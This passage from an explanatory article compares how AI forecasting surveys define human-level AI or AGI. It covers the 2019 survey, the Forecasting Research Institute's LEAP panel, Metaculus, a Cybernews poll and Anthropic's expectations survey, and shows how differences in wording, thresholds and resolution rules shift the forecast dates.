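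The organizers also changed the wording for narrow tasks. The 2016 survey had asked when a lab could do a task within a year if it chose to, while the 2019 survey asked when someone would have "achieved and made public" the result. The change was meant to let a judge tell whether a forecast had come true. The new condition is harder to meet, so an earlier date in 2019 is good evidence that opinion had changed. Forecasts moved earlier for 13 of the 18 tasks in both surveys, including the Putnam mathematics competition by 29 years and a best-selling novel by 25.

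The inference works only if the task stays the same. The organizers mention LEGO as another example of growing optimism. But the 2016 question required non-specialized robot hardware, while the 2019 version allowed "specialized robotics hardware". Unless that is a misprint, the task had become easier.

### Three answers to "most"

| Part | Walsh, 2017 | Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | Zhang's team, 2019 |
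|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Professions | Tasks people do for pay | Tasks in O\*NET |
| Coverage | "Most" | 50, 90 and 99 percent | More than 90 percent |
| Comparator | A typical human | A typical human | The median person paid for the task in 2019 |
| Margin | At least as well | At least as well | Better |
| Cost clause | None | None | None |
| Exclusions | None | None | Tasks that law or culture reserves for humans |
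| 50 percent year | 2061 (AI experts), 2065 (robotics experts) | 2028, 2043 and 2068 | 2060 |

Walsh kept "most" so that he could compare his answers with those from earlier surveys, which let him show that a different group gives different dates for the same wording. But nobody knows what share of professions his respondents took "most" to mean.

The single threshold of 2019 gives one date for one fairly exact event, but two surveys that both asked about 90 percent of paid tasks gave different dates, 2043 for Gruetzemacher and colleagues and 2060 for Zhang's team. The format of the question may account for more than half of that gap. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used only the fixed-probability form. Zhang's team used both forms, and people who got the fixed-probability form expected waits about 43 percent shorter than the others. (The paper gives 57 percent, apparently by treating a coefficient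 on a logarithmic scale as a percentage.) If the combined wait of 41 years lies midway between the two formats in proportional terms, the fixed-probability wait was about 31 years, which gives 2050. The remaining seven years could come from the stricter comparator, from surveying people at the human-level AI conference, or from both.

A series of percentages gives the most information, because a reader who cares about mass unemployment can use the 50 percent milestone and one who cares about the end of paid work can use the 99 percent one. It also takes more effort to answer, since each respondent had to supply 15 numbers for the five milestones. Applying the 2018 percentages to the 2019 list would have shown how much later the forecast dates become as the percentage rises, for tasks that everyone could look up, but neither team asked that.

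## Wordings in use in 2025 and 2026

The 2019 survey set its threshold at more than 90 percent of paid tasks. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large forecasting studies, applied the same percentage to each occupation separately, left out physical work, and used a vote to decide whether the event had happened. Other groups worded their questions about human-level AI quite differently. Forecasters on the website Metaculus were predicting when a machine would pass a short list of tests. The news site Cybernews gave researchers a loose description of intellectual ability, and the AI company Anthropic asked the public and its own staff about eight tasks and about their own jobs.

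### LEAP: better than nine professionals in ten

Since June 2025 the institute has regularly surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel began with more than 300 experts from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy, about 1,400 members of the American public, and 60 superforecasters, people with very accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

The eighth questionnaire, open from April 20 to May 11, 2026, included a question about AGI. As the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains, the term meant a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

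- It can outperform "the 90th percentile professional human employee" in every primarily non-physical occupation, across all sectors, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks that they perform. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
- Its inference cost, meaning the cost of running it, is at most five times the cost of equivalent human labor.

The closest earlier wording is the one from 2019.

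| Part | 2019 wording | LEAP wording, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Tasks in O\*NET | Non-physical tasks in mainly non-physical occupations |
| Coverage | More than 90 percent of all the tasks | Every occupation, and at least 90 percent of the tasks in each |
| Comparator | The median person paid for the task in 2019 | The 90th-percentile professional of 2025 |
| Margin | Better | Better |
| Cost clause | None | At most five times the cost of human labor |
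| Feasibility clause | None | None; the system must be on sale |
| Exclusions | Tasks that law or culture reserves for humans | None beyond physical work |

The same 90 percent threshold works very differently in the two definitions. Suppose there are 500 desk occupations with 20 tasks each, 10,000 in all. Machines meet the 2019 wording if they fail at no more than 999 tasks, which could include every task in 49 occupations. Under LEAP's wording, a system may fail at two tasks in each occupation, or 1,000 altogether, but a third failure in any occupation rules it out. The date therefore depends on when a system can do 18 of the 20 tasks in the hardest occupation.

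A 90th-percentile professional does the job better than about nine in ten of the people paid to do it. This is much clearer than "a typical human" or "human workers", but someone who ranks that high overall may be ordinary at particular tasks. A lawyer at the 90th percentile may be brilliant in court and slow at drafting contracts. It is unclear from the definition whether the machine must beat this lawyer's drafting or that of a lawyer at the 90th percentile for drafting.

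A footnote in the institute's announcement describes the same question more loosely, with AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. In an occupation with 100,000 members, about 10,000 people are at or above the 90th percentile, but only one is the best. A reader who relied on the footnote would think the panel had forecast a much rarer level of ability than it did.

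The institute excluded physical work, which settled a question the 2016 organizers had left open, whether human-level AI must include robots that can do manual jobs. Dishwashing and bricklaying no longer count, and neither do the physical parts of office jobs. Borderline occupations are less clear. Surgery may or may not be "primarily" non-physical, and if it is, the machine has to diagnose patients and plan operations but not perform them.

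The cost clause is looser than the one from 2016, which required machines to be cheaper than workers. The imaginary system that cost $90 an hour against a wage of $30 failed that requirement but would meet this one. Assuming the same two-year halving of costs, a fivefold gap would close in less than five years, so the looser clause probably makes the date only a little earlier. The institute specified inference cost, so the cost of developing the system doesn't count.

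LEAP's definition requires the system to be commercially available, so a system that a company built and kept for its own use would not count as AGI. Like the 2012 wording, the definition refers to a single system, and read literally it excludes a collection of specialist programs.

The institute did not credit any earlier definition in its announcement. The 90 percent figure and the fixed year resemble the 2019 wording, and the cost clause resembles the 2016 wording, but there is no evidence that the institute borrowed them.

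### The dates

The institute first asked for the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It then asked when this would happen, assuming that it did. The median expert gave an 80 percent probability and, on that assumption, a 25 percent chance by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80 percent probability and, on the same assumption, a 50 percent chance by 2047.

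The experts' median of 2050 therefore applies only if the agreement comes before 2100. Multiplying the conditional percentages by 0.8 gives the overall chance.

| By | Chance if agreement comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

Interpolating between 40 and 60 percent puts the overall chance at 50 percent in about 2057. This figure is rough, since the medians come from separate questions and may not describe any one panelist. Even so, 2050 is probably several years too early to be the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not.

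The machine learning researchers who answered ESPAI's 2024 round gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, according to Portfolio. LEAP's date is later, even though its milestone is easier in most respects because it excludes physical work and allows a higher cost. The surveys asked different people, which could explain the gap, but the mix of professions probably doesn't. In LEAP's first three questionnaires, the institute compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists and found significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons, about as many as it would expect by chance.

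Differences in method probably explain some of the gap. ESPAI fits curves that eventually reach 100 percent, so doubts about whether HLMI will ever arrive affect its date less than a one-in-five chance of no agreement affects LEAP's. LEAP's respondents were also forecasting what a group of people would agree on, which could lag behind what machines can do.

### A vote of the panel

The institute wants LEAP's forecasts to be verifiable so that it can eventually find out whose were the most accurate. Some questions are easy to check, such as those in the same questionnaire about the software tasks that METR, a research group, uses to measure AI systems. METR rates each task by the time a human expert needs for it. The median expert expected a system to succeed at eight-hour tasks 80 percent of the time by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037.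 For the end of 2026, the experts predicted 3.4 hours at the same success rate. On May 8, before the questionnaire closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for one of Anthropic's models.

Nobody publishes a comparable measurement for every desk job in the economy, so someone has to judge whether a system meets the definition of AGI. The institute had tried a single judge in a 2022 tournament, in which forecasters estimated the probability that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by various dates, including 2100, when he would be 127. A panel's majority verdict depends less on one person's opinions and health.

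The rule has its own drawbacks, because respondents have to predict what other people will think. An expert who is sure that the technology will exist in 2040, but expects colleagues to take five years to accept it, should answer 2045. The panelists will also apply their own interpretations of borderline cases, such as the surgeon. The institute planned to run LEAP only until 2028, so the vote is hypothetical for most of the forecast years. The announcement doesn't specify whether members of the public, who would greatly outnumber the experts, would vote.

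A similar rule had already caused a mistake in the first report on LEAP, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, by Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025). The institute had described three scenarios for AI in 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, for example, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any human software engineer. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 23 percent for rapid progress, which the institute reported as a 23 percent chance of that scenario.

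Critics raised two objections in November 2025. The first was that choosing the closest of three descriptions is not the same as saying that it has come true. The second, more serious objection was that the answers were predicted shares of a vote, not probabilities. Someone who is certain that 30 percent of the panel will choose rapid progress answers "30 percent", and so does someone who thinks 30 percent is only the most likely result. Similarly, an election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55 percent of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win.

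The institute accepted the criticism and changed the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23 percent of panelists to say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

The 2026 question about AGI does not have this flaw, because the institute asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would agree. The 80 percent is therefore a real probability, but it is the probability of a vote's result. A small difference in how many colleagues a panelist expects to agree can change the answer completely. For example, a panelist certain that 45 percent would agree had to answer 0 percent, and one certain of 55 percent had to answer 100.

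### Metaculus: a list of four tests

Metaculus is a website where anyone can register and make forecasts. Its question about "weakly general AI" uses a task-list criterion. The event happens when somebody devises, tests and publicly announces a single system that can:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver prize in the Loebner competition, an annual contest for conversation programs;
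- score at least 90 percent on a difficult version of the Winograd schema challenge, a test of common sense;
- score as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 of its rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

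The system must be unified enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question. The comparison is with a typical college-educated person, who should be able to do all four things on the list easily.

The Metaculus list is much like the tests at AGI-09, which also included a conversation and school-level problems. But it requires one system to pass every test, so it gives a single date. The question's author may not have known of the earlier survey. The common-sense test uses questions modelled on an older puzzle, about the councilmen and the women, which Michie retold just before the 1972 poll. The questions are named after Terry Winograd, who devised the puzzle.

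A list like this can be judged without a vote, and forecasters don't have to guess what "most professions" means. But it is now difficult partly because of conditions that have little to do with general ability. In 2023, OpenAI put GPT-4 at the 89th percentile on SAT mathematics, well above the required score. However, a language model that has read much of the web has almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams, so it could answer every question correctly and still fail. The Loebner competition has not taken place since 2019, so a judge would have to decide what would have won its prize.

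In 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus was a date before 2030, roughly twenty years earlier than the date from LEAP's experts. The Metaculus forecasters are volunteers who chose the question, and they may expect faster progress than LEAP's experts. But even a forecaster who agreed with LEAP's experts about everything should give an earlier date for the four tests in the Metaculus question, because a program could pass them all without being able to do any job.

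### The Cybernews poll: a loose definition

Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online between October 1 and 9, 2026. Playtech's Romanian-language report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) gives the definition of AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some it was not originally trained for, at least as well as a well-trained person.

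The answers were:

- 22.3 percent thought AGI already existed;
- 24.3 percent expected it within two years;
- 19.4 percent expected it in three to five years;
- 3.9 percent thought it could never exist.

In a group of 103, these percentages correspond to 23, 25, 20 and 4 people. The middle respondent, the 52nd, expected AGI in three to five years, that is, between 2029 and 2031.

The definition helps to explain why so many researchers thought AGI had arrived. It sets no minimum for "a wide range", so a respondent could reasonably decide that the chatbots of 2026 already covered one. It doesn't require the machine to do whole jobs or cost less than a certain amount, and it allows any number of failures outside the range. It is also unclear whether a well-trained person is someone with a good general education or someone trained for the task in question. The difference matters for a task such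 as writing a legal letter, which a chatbot may do better than most graduates but worse than most lawyers.

The condition about training is unusual because most of the earlier wordings depend only on what a machine can do. This wording, like the Metaculus limits on SAT exams and playing time, also depends on how the machine learned to do it. The condition was probably meant to exclude narrow programs such as chess computers. It is hard to apply to a language model, which is trained on an enormous variety of text. A respondent could argue either that the model has practiced nearly everything or that it was only trained to predict words.

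The answers to another question suggest that some respondents were using a loose sense of AGI or answering quickly. In that question, 19.4 percent, or 20 people, thought that current methods were enough to reach AGI, while 52.4 percent thought that it would take a fundamental breakthrough. If AGI already exists, current methods must be enough, yet at least three of the 23 people who said it existed did not say that they were.

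Cybernews asked separately about superintelligence, a system that considerably exceeds the best human experts in a wide range of intellectual fields. 5.9 percent thought such a system existed. The range of tasks is as vague as before, so comparing the system with the best experts and requiring a larger margin probably account for most of the drop from 22.3 percent.

The poll is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Even for a random sample of 103 people, a result of 22 percent would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Playtech doesn't report how Cybernews selected the researchers or how many ignored the invitation. Some respondents qualified through preprints, which don't require peer review, and 43.7 percent of all respondents were from Europe. The poll took place shortly after several weeks of public warnings about AI from people in the industry, which may have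 influenced who answered and what they said.

### Anthropic's survey: Nobel-level discoveries and one's own job

The same month, Anthropic published *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey that covered eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, instead of a single milestone for human-level AI. It compared the expectations of 10,980 American adults with those of 1,334 Anthropic employees. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do each task as well as a skilled professional, whether or not companies would actually use it, according to a summary in Korean, Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

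The instruction to disregard use by companies is the same idea as "Think feasibility, not adoption" in the 2016 survey. Sacher and colleagues also asked about adoption in a separate part of the questionnaire. This is probably a better way to separate feasibility from adoption, because people who expect companies to adopt AI slowly can say so there.

The comparison with a skilled professional works well for emails but badly for the hardest task, making a discovery that deserves a Nobel Prize. Most skilled scientists never make one, so a machine could match them without making one either. Respondents presumably ignored the professional and considered only whether AI could make such a discovery. Thirty-nine percent of the adults and 91 percent of the staff thought that it could by 2030. When the polling company, Morning Consult, repeated the question with 7,613 adults in September, the share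 had risen to 44 percent, as NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* (2026) reports.

The two groups also had different answers to choose from. The adults could say they didn't know, while the staff had no such option, though they could skip questions. Between 12 and 21 percent of the adults said they didn't know, depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left them out of the percentages. If they had been counted, the share of adults who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 would have been about 31 to 34 percent.

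The two groups agreed much more about the present. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* (2026) reports that about a quarter of each thought AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a skilled professional would. For 2027, the figures were about 90 percent of staff and 38 percent of adults. The wording does not explain the gap, since both groups read the same description and gave similar answers about the present.

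Sacher and colleagues also asked what share of respondents' own working hours AI would be able to cover by 2030. This employment criterion covers only one job, which the respondent knows well. Employed adults gave an average of 28 percent and Anthropic's staff 75 percent. Over half of the staff, but only 5 percent of employed adults, expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work.

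Differences in work and AI use account for about 12 of the 47 percentage points between the two averages. Many American workers drive, clean or look after people, while Anthropic's staff work mostly at computers. But even among Americans in computing, engineering and science, TecnoAndroid reports an average of only 33 percent, rising to 40 percent for those who regularly use AI.

Respondents to this question estimated a quantity for a chosen year, whereas those in most earlier surveys gave a date for a fixed quantity. Sacher and colleagues put the answers into the economic model behind Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive tool that estimates growth, wages and unemployment from the user's expectations about AI. According to Park, the median adult's answers imply that the American economy would grow by 5.4 percent in 2030, and the median employee's imply 17.1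 percent. A date for HLMI would have been little use in this model, because much of the economic effect could come before machines master every task.

The 1,334 staff in Anthropic's internal poll came from every department of the company, so they are not an expert sample like ESPAI's. TecnoAndroid points out that the company has a conflict of interest, because it sells AI and its value depends on what people expect AI to do. But the staff use the most advanced systems every day, and ESPAI's organizers think their own sample contains too few such people.

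In their key findings, Sacher and colleagues do not credit any earlier survey for the wordings. The Nobel-level discovery resembles the 2009 milestone of "Nobel-quality" scientific work, but a machine might make one great discovery by searching through millions of chemical compounds without being able to do the work of a leading scientist in general. A likelier source is a prediction by Anthropic, which told the White House's science office in March 2025 that it expected AI systems by 2027 to match the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The company may have turned its own prediction into a question, although the key findings don't mention that statement either.
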